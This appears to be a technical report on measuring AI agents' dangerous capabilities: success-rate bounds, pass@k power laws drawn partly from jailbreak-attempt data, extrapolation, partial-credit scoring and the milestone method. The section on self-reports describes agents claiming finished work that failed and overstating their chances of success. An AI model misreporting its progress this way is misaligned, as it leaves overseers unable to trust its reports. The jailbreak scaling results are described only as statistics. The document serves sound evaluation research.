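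An upper bound on the success rate gives a lower bound on the average cost of a success. After 100 failed runs at $10 each, or $1,000 in total, the success rate is probably below 3%, so a success costs at least $340 on average, which is hardly reassuring. An evaluator who relies only on repeated runs must spend about three times the cost they want to rule out. To show that an attacker would need more than $1 million on average for a particular task, the evaluator would have to pay for about $3 million of failed runs. Splitting a task into stages can provide more information for the same money.

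Whether an attacker would pay depends partly on the alternatives. METR's review of metrics describes an extension of the cost formula by Erol and colleagues. For each problem, it takes the cheapest option among the available models and a qualified human expert. If an expert would charge $20,000 for a piece of work, an agent that does it for $4,000 is much cheaper, even though it fails 399 times out of 400. If the expert would charge $500, the agent adds little unless no expert is willing to help.

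The attacker also needs a way to recognise a success. METR quotes Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that retrying helps most when correct answers are easy to check. Their example is AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. Its accuracy rose from close to 0% on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. METR also quotes Brown and colleagues, who found that in areas without automatic checks, common ways of picking an answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred samples. A majority vote is especially useless when successes are rare, because the right answer is in a tiny minority.

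Whether an agent submits an answer isn't much of a signal either. In 93% of its unsuccessful runs, the coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* submitted a patch that the tests rejected.

Even a fairly good checker can accept more false successes than real ones. Suppose the agent succeeds once in 400 runs and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. In 400 runs, the attacker will get on average one real success and about four false ones, and will need another way to tell them apart. A checker that misses half the real successes doubles the expected cost. The cost of each attempt should also include any money spent on checking. Trying out an exploit on a private copy of the target costs almost nothing, but testing a laboratory procedure might cost far more than the tokens that produced it, so a low success rate is a much bigger obstacle for laboratory procedures.

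### Why success over many tasks can follow a power law

The share of a whole set of tasks that a model solves at least once grows with the number of attempts in a different way from pass@k on a single task. Brown and colleagues studied this for mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests it should refuse. Each allowed up to 10,000 attempts per task. For most models, they found approximately

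−log(average pass@k) = a × k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. When average pass@k is near 100%, the left side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. That share therefore falls as a power of k, which is slow. On a single task, by contrast, the chance of having failed every time is (1 − p)^k and falls exponentially, which is very fast. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the individual tasks in these data and found that each did follow the exponential pattern.

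They attribute this to a heavy tail of very hard tasks in the set. After any number of attempts, the model has solved nearly all the easier tasks, and most of the remaining tasks have tiny success rates. The table shows a calculated example in which half the tasks have a success rate of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on.

| Attempts per task | Chance that a task with a 1% success rate is still unsolved | Share of the whole set still unsolved |
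|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 8% |

The share in the last column halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with b = 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, for large k, a power law with exponent b appears if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. Under mild conditions, it appears only if the density has this form.

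The fitted exponents for seven small open models, the Pythia family, ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 on 128 mathematics problems, with larger models improving faster. On the fitted curve for the largest model, the average success rate rises from about 1.6% with one attempt to about 87% with 10,000. For text jailbreaks of six commercial models from 2024, the exponents ranged from 0.26 to 0.49.

Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct did not fit the pattern. The success rate of jailbreaks against it rose faster than any power law, because every harmful prompt in the set worked at least once within the 10,000 attempts. For this model, the set had no tail of nearly impossible prompts to slow the rise. This supports the explanation, but it also shows that a new set of tasks may not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the heavy tails come partly from benchmark designers deliberately including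 a spread of difficulty, and partly from researchers preferring to study striking patterns. They also acknowledge that the jailbreak attempts were not strictly independent. Hughes and colleagues sampled in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the heavy tail's exponent is below 1, as in all the fits above, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is theoretically infinite. In a real set of tasks, a few of the hardest take up nearly all the attempts. An attacker who doesn't care which target they breach can avoid this by trying each target once, then returning to the unsolved ones. Meir and colleagues prove that this order solves the most tasks for a given budget when nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard.

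Suppose half the targets have a success rate of 10% and half have 0.1%. Repeating attempts on each target until one succeeds takes 505 attempts per success on average. Trying each target only once takes about 20, as long as there are new targets to try. The number of attempts needed to succeed at one hard task can therefore greatly overstate the number needed to do some harm somewhere.

### Predicting thousands of attempts from a few

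Evaluators can rarely run thousands of attempts per task, so they extrapolate from fewer. The common method takes logarithms of both sides of the power law and fits a straight line to the results for small values of k. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes several faults in this method. The fitted points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are much less precise than others. The set of tasks may not follow a power law at all, or may follow one only beyond the observed values of k. In the paper's tests, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

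They model the tasks' success rates directly, in three steps:

1. Spend each new attempt on the task with the fewest successes so far, and if several are tied, on the one with the fewest attempts. Easy tasks quickly drop out, which saves attempts for the hard ones.
2. Assume that the success rates of all tasks come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Find the values that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely. Statisticians call the resulting model for the counts beta-binomial.
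3. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution to predict the share of tasks solved within k attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and jailbreak prompts, with 100 to 200 tasks per set. They used 10 to 10,000 attempts per set to predict the results of up to 10,000 attempts per task. They checked the predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts per task, or at least a million per set, so even the largest sample used for prediction was at most 1% of that number. Their predictions were the most accurate across models and datasets. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which also fits a distribution but first sorts the measured rates into bins, consistently underestimated success at large k.

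The most exact error figures come from simulated tasks. With 64 tasks, 256 attempts in total and a prediction for k = 1,000, the new method had a mean squared error of 0.000006, or a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. The earlier method was off by about 5 points when its attempts were allocated among tasks in the same way, and by about 17 points when they were divided equally. This test was easy for the new method because the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a beta distribution, and the correct answer was 99.9%.

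Impossible tasks are harder to handle. In another simulation, half the tasks had a 30% success rate and half had zero, so the true share of solved tasks could never exceed 50%. When every task got the same small number of attempts, the model's estimates did not separate impossible tasks from merely hard ones, and it predicted too much success. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks corrected this, because each further failure lowers a task's plausible success rate. But the advantage mostly disappears when nearly all the tasks are hard, as is often true when current AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities. There are then few easy tasks to save attempts on.

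Even the ground truth can miss very small success rates. If an agent's success rate on a task is 1 in 10,000, it has a 37% chance of failing every one of 10,000 attempts, which would make the task look impossible.

### One task with no success

If the agent has never completed a task, these methods can't estimate its success rate on that task from the failures alone. They assume that the task resembles the others in the set, so the estimate depends heavily on what the others are like. The next table shows this for two invented sets of tasks, each with an average success rate of 1%. The second set has many more tasks that are close to impossible. In each set, the agent has failed one particular task 100 times.

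| | First set (α = 1, β = 99) | Second set (α = 0.1, β = 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over the set | 1% | 1% |
| Expected success rate on the task after 100 failures | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Chance of at least one success in 1,000 more runs | 83% | 21% |

The same 100 failures imply that success is likely in one case and unlikely in the other, and the runs on that task can't show which is right. So the evaluator has to argue that the task belongs with the rest of the set. This is reasonable for one programming problem among 200 drawn from the same competitions, but much more doubtful for a long attack on a power station grouped with a hundred short hacking puzzles. The upper bound of 3% doesn't depend on this assumption, and an evaluator who reports an extrapolated figure should give the bound next to it.

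### From mathematics problems to agent runs

The tests by Schaeffer and Kazdan and their colleagues used models that produced single answers to short problems. Agent runs are far more expensive. At $10 per run, 10,000 attempts at each of 128 tasks would cost nearly $13 million, so hardly anyone could afford to check an extrapolation in the same way. Making an extrapolation is more affordable. The 5,000 runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* are within the range of total attempts that Kazdan and colleagues used. For long tasks, though, there may not be enough different tasks to fit a distribution. AISI's published results on its two cyber ranges come from ten attempts at each, and two tasks are too few to show the shape of a distribution's tail.

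The success rates of agent tasks may also be distributed differently from those of short problems. If a task has ten steps and each must succeed, a 90% chance per step gives 35% overall, 50% gives 0.1%, and 30% gives 0.0006%. Moderate differences in step difficulty spread the overall rates over several orders of magnitude, which would probably make the tail heavier. Some tasks may also require a skill the agent lacks, like the agent described earlier that always gets stuck at step nine. Its success rate is exactly zero, a value to which a beta distribution gives no probability. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version of their model that allows a share of tasks to be impossible, which seems the safer choice for agents.

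Another assumption is that p stays the same across attempts. This holds when a program sends the same prompt to the same model 10,000 times. A determined person would read the failed transcripts, change the instructions and try again, so p could rise. Identical runs would then underestimate what that person could achieve.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* gives some evidence on repeated attempts by agents. Each task got between 6 and 31 runs, and at least one version of the coding agent solved 107 of the 263 tasks (41%) at least once. The unmodified agent succeeded in 20% of its runs. Retrying and small modifications together about doubled the share, but there were too few runs to show the shape of the tail.

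Meir and colleagues also tested their method of spreading attempts with a coding agent that fixes real software faults. They report that the method substantially reduced the attempts, tokens and money needed to solve a given number of tasks. Their proof holds for any distribution of success rates, so this result doesn't show that a beta distribution fits agent tasks or that a forecast from ten runs would hold at 1,000. A direct test would need tasks that the agent nearly always fails but that are cheap enough to run thousands of times.

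## Scoring partial progress by completed steps

A hundred failed runs put an upper limit on an agent's success rate, but they don't show whether the agent got stuck at the beginning or near the end. To find out, an evaluator can divide the task into milestones and check how many of them each run reached, as AISI does when it counts steps on its cyber ranges. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, uses a general formula for such a partial-progress score:

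score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here sᵢ is the result of check i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is its weight. If all weights are equal and each check is pass/fail, the score is the share of milestones the run reached. Choosing the checks and weights is the hard part.

### Choosing the milestones

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) takes its milestones for hacking tasks from public write-ups of the solutions. The milestones include recovering a password and gaining a first foothold on the target machine, and the agent may use any tool to reach them. Each task has only one solution path, which makes scoring easy. On a task with several solutions, milestones from a single write-up would give too little credit to an agent that takes another route.

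Judging every action separately has the same problem, because several different actions may be right at each point of a long task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that a correct step therefore has no clear definition. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids this by inspecting the computer only at the end of the run. It runs an average of 27 checks per task on the final state, in no fixed order. The agent can take any route, but it gets no credit for work that it later undid or that left no trace.

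Some milestones make sense only after others. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, a check counts as failed if a check it depends on has failed. *γ-Scape* (2026), a simulated world for agents that move around and handle objects, gives credit for a step only if the agent had completed the earlier steps by the previous observation, so an agent can't get credit for two successive steps from a single observation. Purely technical steps have zero weight, so an agent can't raise its score by completing them.

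Dependencies can also stop an agent from earning credit for doing nothing. Some checks in *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Apple computers, verify that the agent has not damaged existing files. If these checks were scored on their own, an agent that never starts would earn credit for them. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a set of PowerPoint tasks, prevents this by requiring a score of zero for an agent that makes no relevant progress.

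### Automatic checks and model judges

A program can easily check whether a file exists or a number is correct, but not whether a summary is faithful to its source. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, therefore use both programs and language models as judges. Their 110 tasks, with about 25 checks each, require an agent to research a topic on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert who reviewed 100 verdicts agreed with 82% of them. Writing a task and its checks took 9 to 18 hours.

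Wrong verdicts distort the full-success rate more than the partial score. If each of 25 checks wrongly rejected correct work 1% of the time, a perfect run would lose one percentage point of partial credit on average, but 22% of perfect runs would fail at least one check and be counted as failures.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani et al., 2026) relies on a model judge alone. It describes each milestone in a sentence, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and the judge decides from the transcript whether the agent achieved it. The final verdict is the majority over several runs of the judge. This method is easy to set up because the judge needs no access to the environment. But repetition only removes random errors, so a judge that consistently mistakes a plausible claim for real work will still be wrong. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lets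 the judge abstain when the transcript contains too little evidence, which seems better than forcing a guess. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judges decide only 11.5% of the total score, and never more than half the score of any task.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Benchmark designers weight milestones in different ways. Khanal and colleagues weight each subtask by how critical it is. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, gives safety checks the largest weights so that an agent can't make up for leaking personal information by completing many routine steps. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking tasks, sets the whole score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement.

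These choices can determine which agent looks better. Suppose two agents try to move a small shop's website to a new server. The table gives invented results, the time each part would take a person, and weights for how much each part matters to the owner.

| Milestone | Human time | Importance | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files | 10 min | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Set up the web server | 20 min | 10% | Yes | Yes |
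| Redirect the web address | 10 min | 10% | Yes | No |
| Set up email | 20 min | 10% | Yes | No |
| Convert the customer database | 240 min | 25% | No | Yes |
| Connect the payment system | 120 min | 10% | No | No |
| Keep outsiders out of the customer data | 60 min | 30% | Yes | No |
| Score with equal weights | | | 71% | 43% |
| Score weighted by human time | | | 25% | 56% |
| Score weighted by importance | | | 65% | 40% |

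Agent A leads with equal weights because it did most of the quick parts. Agent B leads when the weights follow human time, because it did the longest part. When the weights follow importance, agent A leads, but only because it never moved the database and so had no customer data on the new server to expose. If the evaluator makes the last check depend on converting the database, agent A's score falls to 35% and agent B leads. Under a rule like the one in *Bank-World*, agent B could get zero for exposing customer data.

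When the steps have a fixed order and none can be skipped, changing the weights can't reverse the ranking of two single runs, because the run that got further has completed every step the other did. It can still reverse the ranking of two agents' average scores over several runs. Suppose one agent always completes eight of ten steps, while another completes five in half its runs and all ten in the other half. With equal weights, the first agent leads by 80% to 75%. If the last two steps carry half the weight, the second leads by 66% to 50%.

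Evaluators should therefore set the weights before they see any results, as *γ-Scape* does. The time a human would need is a reasonable, if imperfect, default for measuring how much work remains. Publishing the result of every check would let readers apply their own weights.

### Average share, furthest step and best run

An evaluator also has to combine the scores of several runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task with ten ordered steps four times and completes 2, 3, 3 and 8 steps. Its average score is 40%, and its best is 80%.

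The furthest step and the share agree here only because the agent couldn't continue after a failure, whereas in *Multi-step SWE* it can. An agent that fails step three of ten and passes the other nine has a share of 90% and reaches step ten, but it passed only two steps before its first failure. A report that gives the furthest step should make clear whether that is the last step the agent reached or the last one it passed before its first failure.

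For the best run over a whole set of tasks, Chong and colleagues define

MaxProgressRate@k = average over all tasks of max(progress₁, …, progressₖ)

where progressⱼ is the share of milestones that run j reached on a task. If the evaluator replaces each share with 1 for a complete run and 0 for any other, the formula gives average pass@k. Like pass@k, MaxProgressRate@k grows with k. In the example it is 80% for k = 4. Averaging over the six possible pairs of runs gives 55% for k = 2, and for k = 1 it is the plain average of 40%.

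The best run is informative if an attacker could retry and would recognise a good attempt. But taking the highest score also favours runs that a judge has overrated, and this bias grows with the number of runs.

Scores can also fall during a run, although Chong and colleagues assume that an agent can't undo a milestone. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked that assumption by scoring each run every 30 minutes for up to three hours. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 5 points below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can spoil an earlier achievement. Improvement was more common. The average score rose from 29% at 30 minutes to 43% at the end, and 60 runs reached the passing mark of 95% only after the first half hour.

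### Partial and full scores compared

Several benchmarks from 2026 publish both pass/fail and partial-credit scores. Each of the 69 tasks in *Multi-step SWE* is a chain of 5 to 15 software requests, such as carrying a program through successive versions of a standard. The agent has two to four hours for each request. Nine models made four runs at each task, and 38 of the tasks went unsolved. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* repairs the 46 command-line tasks of the first version and adds 31. In 30 of the new tasks, an agent sees examples of what a hidden program does and has to write a program that behaves the same way. On these 30 tasks, Li and colleagues report an average score of 22% under pass/fail scoring and 65% with partial credit.

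The average partial score makes failing agents look closer to success than they are, because completed runs contribute 100% to it. The average for the failed runs alone follows from the published figures:

average score on failed runs = (average partial score − full-success rate) ÷ (1 − full-success rate)

The table applies this to one strong agent from each benchmark. The result for *Multi-step SWE* is approximate, since its tasks differ in length.

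| Benchmark | Agent | Average partial score | Full success | Average score on failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-step SWE* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 18.5% | 47% |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 43% | 46% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 21% | 43% |
| Office tasks by Gill and colleagues | Comet browser with Claude Opus 4.7 | 65% | 2.7% | 64% |
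| *MacAgentBench*, tasks with several applications | GPT-5.4 | 64% | 49% | 30% |

Comet has the highest score on the tasks it fails, but also by far the lowest rate of full success. The scores in the last column depend heavily on how many easy checks each benchmark contains, so we can't use them to tell which of these agents is closest to completing the tasks it fails. Partial scores are more useful for comparing agents within one benchmark. In *MacAgentBench*, two weak models each completed 1.4% of the tasks, but one earned 12.9% of the credit and the other 8.9%.

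Partial scores and completion rates can't be compared, even on the same tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). If one report gives a completion rate of 20% and a later one gives a partial score of 50%, the agent may not have improved. Scores also depend on the set of tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives results for 82 of the 108 *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, from a later release, and counts one task as zero because its setup failed, so neither its partial scores nor its completion rates are comparable with the original ones.

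### From "80% done" to "nearly there"

An agent that completes 80% of a task's steps may still be far from finishing it, because the remaining steps are often harder and the work so far is often flawed.

An agent may stop before finishing a task even when its steps are equal. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked agents to collect a given number of items from a software project. Each item was fairly easy to find. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine tasks under each test condition when 100 were required. Agents in these tests often stopped too early or submitted the same item twice.

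Most tasks have very unequal steps. In some tasks of *Multi-step SWE*, the first step requires a complete working system, and the reference solution for one of these is about 37,000 lines of code. Later steps change much less. An agent that passes only the first of eight steps may have done most of the work but scores 12.5%. The score overstates progress in tasks where the easy checks come first or outnumber the hard ones. One slide deck that Comet made for Gill and colleagues passed 59% of its checks, but they describe it as practically unusable because its layout was a mess. On a stricter score, the share of sections in which every check passed, the deck got only 14%.

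Partial scores also count steps that an agent passes after failing an earlier one, when the run can no longer succeed. Across all models in *Multi-step SWE*, 34.9% of runs in the first fifth of a task had passed every step so far, compared with 9.0% in the last fifth. For every model, the sharpest drop came between the first and second fifths. The share of steps passed fell much less from the first fifth to the last, from 40.7% to 27.8%. So about two thirds of the steps passed in the last fifth belonged to runs that had already failed an earlier step.

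Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Mistakes carried forward in the code probably explain part of the difference, but some of it may come from comparing strong models on easy tasks with weak models on hard ones. To separate these effects, an evaluator would have to start agents from a correct version of the earlier work.

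An early mistake can also stay hidden. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies nearly 7,000 mistakes by agents doing software and computer tasks. In software tasks, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Yet the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of failed runs across both kinds of task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes its backups too early while repairing a database. It may complete several more steps before it needs the backups, and each of those steps adds to its score.

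An agent can also earn points for steps that don't bring it closer to completing the task. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a check of only the waypoints would accept a driving route. Chong and colleagues treat booking a flight and booking a hotel as interchangeable parts of planning a trip. This works as long as both are available. If the agent books a non-refundable hotel for a night when there are no flights, it has half the points but is further from a usable trip than when it started.

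On the nine hardest tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, no model scored more than 20%. Li and colleagues conclude that the unsolved tasks are hard mainly because they require sustained debugging and repair, rather than because of a single missing final step. A low score like this is fairly good evidence that an agent is far from finishing, provided the checks recognise other valid routes. A high score is weaker evidence that the agent is close, because the evaluator still has to check which steps are missing and whether the agent can do them at all. Evaluators also can't treat the score as a probability of success, because estimating that requires success rates for the separate stages.

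### What agents report about their own progress

Asking the agent how far it has got would take much less work than writing 25 checks per task. Cai and colleagues measure the error in such reports as the difference between the reported and verified counts, divided by the target count. An agent that has collected 60 of 100 items but reports 90 has an error of 0.3.

Agents often report that they have finished when they haven't. In 52% of the failed steps in *Multi-step SWE*, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Steps with such a report failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps, so the reports were weak evidence of success. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, because its steps failed 26% of the time when it made such a report and 43% of the time overall. Li and colleagues found that 92% of claims of completion came from runs that never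 passed. This figure is high partly because the software rejected each false claim and let the agent continue, so one run could include many false claims. GPT-6 Astra claimed to have finished an average of 24 times per unsolved run.

Reports that agents make during a task have different faults. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents end each message with a label for the current stage, such as "about to act" or "completed", and compared the label with the task's actual state. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% in between. Among the five systems that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already left, so these agents mostly understated their progress. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle, once the researchers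 disregarded a formatting error, but only 48% of the time after completion. Its wrong labels after completion also named an earlier stage.

Agents mostly overestimate the chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran three models on 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

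| Model | Average estimate after the run | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A consistent overestimate would be easy to correct if successful runs received higher estimates than failed ones, but they barely did. Given one successful and one failed run, the successful one received the higher estimate between 51% and 58% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, describes stated confidence as useful for ranking, though not as a probability unless it is recalibrated.

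Estimates during a run are no better. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that average confidence was 77% halfway through long tasks, but the agents completed only 31% of them. A falling estimate isn't a reliable sign of failure either. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones.

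Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overestimate by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so the instruction did not help tell them apart. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates fell more for bad solutions, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

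## Multiplying the success rates of successive stages

A partial-progress score shows how far an agent got, but not how likely it is to finish. The milestone method estimates that likelihood by measuring the agent's success rate at each stage of a task and multiplying the rates. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024 for dangerous-capability evaluations, where an agent may fail every full run. Højmark and colleagues tested it later that year, and nobody seems to have repeated their test with newer agents.

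### How the method works

The evaluator divides the task into stages that each end in a milestone, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the agent many times from the start and record how often it reaches the first milestone.
2. Set up the files, tools and message history as if the agent had just reached that milestone, and record how often it reaches the next one from there.
3. Repeat this for every later stage.
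4. Multiply the success rates.

In symbols,

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that an agent which has reached milestone 1 goes on to reach milestone 2. If an agent succeeds at three stages 50%, 20% and 10% of the time, the estimate for the whole task is 1%.

The formula assumes that the agent can complete the task only by reaching every milestone in the given order. One of the original tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, fits this assumption well because the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address. Another task, building a small web product, fits less well because the agent could have installed its web software before signing up for a data service, the reverse of the milestone order.

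Stage rates also help show where an agent has difficulty. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which tests security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing its earlier results mostly because it had not got far enough to have any.

To learn about the later stages, an evaluator has to start the agent there, which takes work because each stage needs a prepared starting state. Counting how many full runs reach each milestone avoids this work but can't replace it. If 40 of 100 runs reach the first milestone, 8 reach the second and none reach the third, the stage rates are 40%, 20% and zero. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a navigation benchmark, points out that rates counted this way always multiply to the share of complete runs, which the evaluator already knew was zero. There is also no rate for a fourth stage, because no run got that far.

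### Why it needs fewer runs

Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each one once in 20 tries, so it completes the task once in 400 runs. An evaluator could make 100 full runs, or 100 attempts at each stage. About 95 of the full runs will fail at the first stage and provide no information about the second. As calculated earlier, there is a 78% chance that all 100 full runs fail, which would make the estimated success rate zero. The milestone method has only about a 1.2% chance of giving an estimate of zero, because that requires all 100 attempts at one of the stages to fail.

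The variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its mean, measures the advantage more fully. For N full runs with success rate q, it is

q(1 − q) ÷ N = 0.0025 × 0.9975 ÷ 100 = 0.0000249

At each stage, the measured success rate has a mean of p = 0.05 and a variance of v = p(1 − p) ÷ N = 0.000475. The mean of its square is p² + v. Because the attempts at the two stages are independent, the product of the two rates has a variance of

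(p² + v)² − p⁴ = 2p²v + v² = 0.0000026

This is about 9.6 times smaller than the variance for full runs. Simulating the example ten million times gives a ratio of 9.5. Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task into stages never increases the variance, as long as each stage gets as many attempts as there would have been full runs. They leave out the v² term, which would raise the ratio here to 10.5, but their result also holds with the exact formula.

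Adding stages makes the estimate more precise, but each extra stage helps less. The table gives calculated values for a task that the agent completes once in 400 runs, assuming all stages are equally hard and each gets 100 attempts. The typical error is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) divided by the true success rate.

| Number of stages | Success rate at each stage | Typical error |
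|---|---|---|
| 1 (full runs) | 0.25% | 200% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% |
| 4 | 22% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 30% |
| 16 | 69% | 27% |

These figures overstate the method's advantage a little because they assume that 100 attempts at each of two half-length stages cost the same as 100 full runs. If the evaluator can stop a full run as soon as it fails the first stage, most full runs cost half as much. The same money then pays for about 190 full runs, and the variance ratio falls from 9.6 to about 5. Preparing the starting states also adds to the method's cost.

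### A test on ten tasks

A precise estimate can still be wrong. Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with actual success rates on ten short tasks, such as calculating with a data file or following puzzles from one folder to the next. The tasks had between two and eight stages, and many came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted six of them and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo the other four, with 100 full runs per task and 100 attempts per stage. Both models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well current agents perform, but the comparison still tests the method.

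They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in order, which makes the method's main assumption true by definition. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted, as it usually does in practice. Four of the ten tasks show the range of results.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Success under strict grading | Success by final answer |
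|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise a program after seeing its output | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |

Under strict grading, the observed success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one task, the program revision. When only the final answer counted, it was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks and within it for the other three.

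Two of those seven misses are weak evidence because the observed rates were less than two percentage points above the upper limit, and a rate measured from 100 runs can easily be off by four. The evidence that the estimates run low is much stronger, since the estimate was below the final-answer rate for all ten tasks. A bigger limitation is that evaluators need the method for tasks that agents almost never complete, and only the program revision was such a task. The agents completed the other nine at least 20% of the time.

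### Why the estimates were too low

An agent can finish a task in ways that the milestones don't cover. It can do the steps in a different order, as when solving a crossword or fixing several bugs. It can also skip a step. One milestone in the test had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that failed it still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly and continuing. An agent can also take an unexpected route. For a question about how long a marathon runner would need to cover the distance to the Moon, the milestones required a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Sometimes an agent completes a step but gets no credit, for instance because it forgets to submit the intermediate answer.

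The product leaves out all of these successes. Even with perfectly measured stage rates, the method estimates only the chance of completing the task by the planned route, which is a lower bound on the chance of completing it at all. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually want an upper bound, because an underestimate makes the agent look less dangerous than it is. The error can also be large when success is rare. If the planned route works once in 400 runs and an overlooked shortcut works once in 100, the real success rate is five times the estimate.

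This also limits how far an evaluator should split a task. Going from eight stages to sixteen barely reduces the random error, but adds eight milestones that the agent might skip or reach in another order. Højmark and colleagues expect the underestimate to grow as tasks become more complex, because fixed milestones cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

### The state in which each stage begins

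The method also depends on how the evaluator prepares the later stages. Phuong and colleagues started each one from a "golden solution", a correct human-written solution to the earlier stages. Højmark and colleagues instead saved every transcript in which the agent passed a stage, and began each attempt at the next stage from a randomly chosen one, with the agent's earlier messages intact. This keeps the agent's own habits and mistakes in the test, but it works only if the agent sometimes passes the earlier stage.

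The choice of starting state for the second stage can change the estimate a great deal. In the program-revision task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first stage, and all seven solutions seemed poor. The 100 attempts at the second stage therefore began from only seven different states, and almost none succeeded, so the estimate for the whole task was 0.1%. When the researchers reran the second stage from a golden solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The observed success rate under strict grading was 1%.

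In this example, the starting state changed the estimate by a factor of more than 40. We can't tell which estimate was closer to the true rate, or whether one was too low and the other too high, because the observed 1% is a single success in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

Evidence from software tasks suggests that golden solutions often make later stages look too easy. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) describes results from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same agents could fix from a correct start. Some of this difference probably comes from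 failed earlier repairs, which don't matter for the milestone method because it only needs the success rate after every earlier stage has succeeded.

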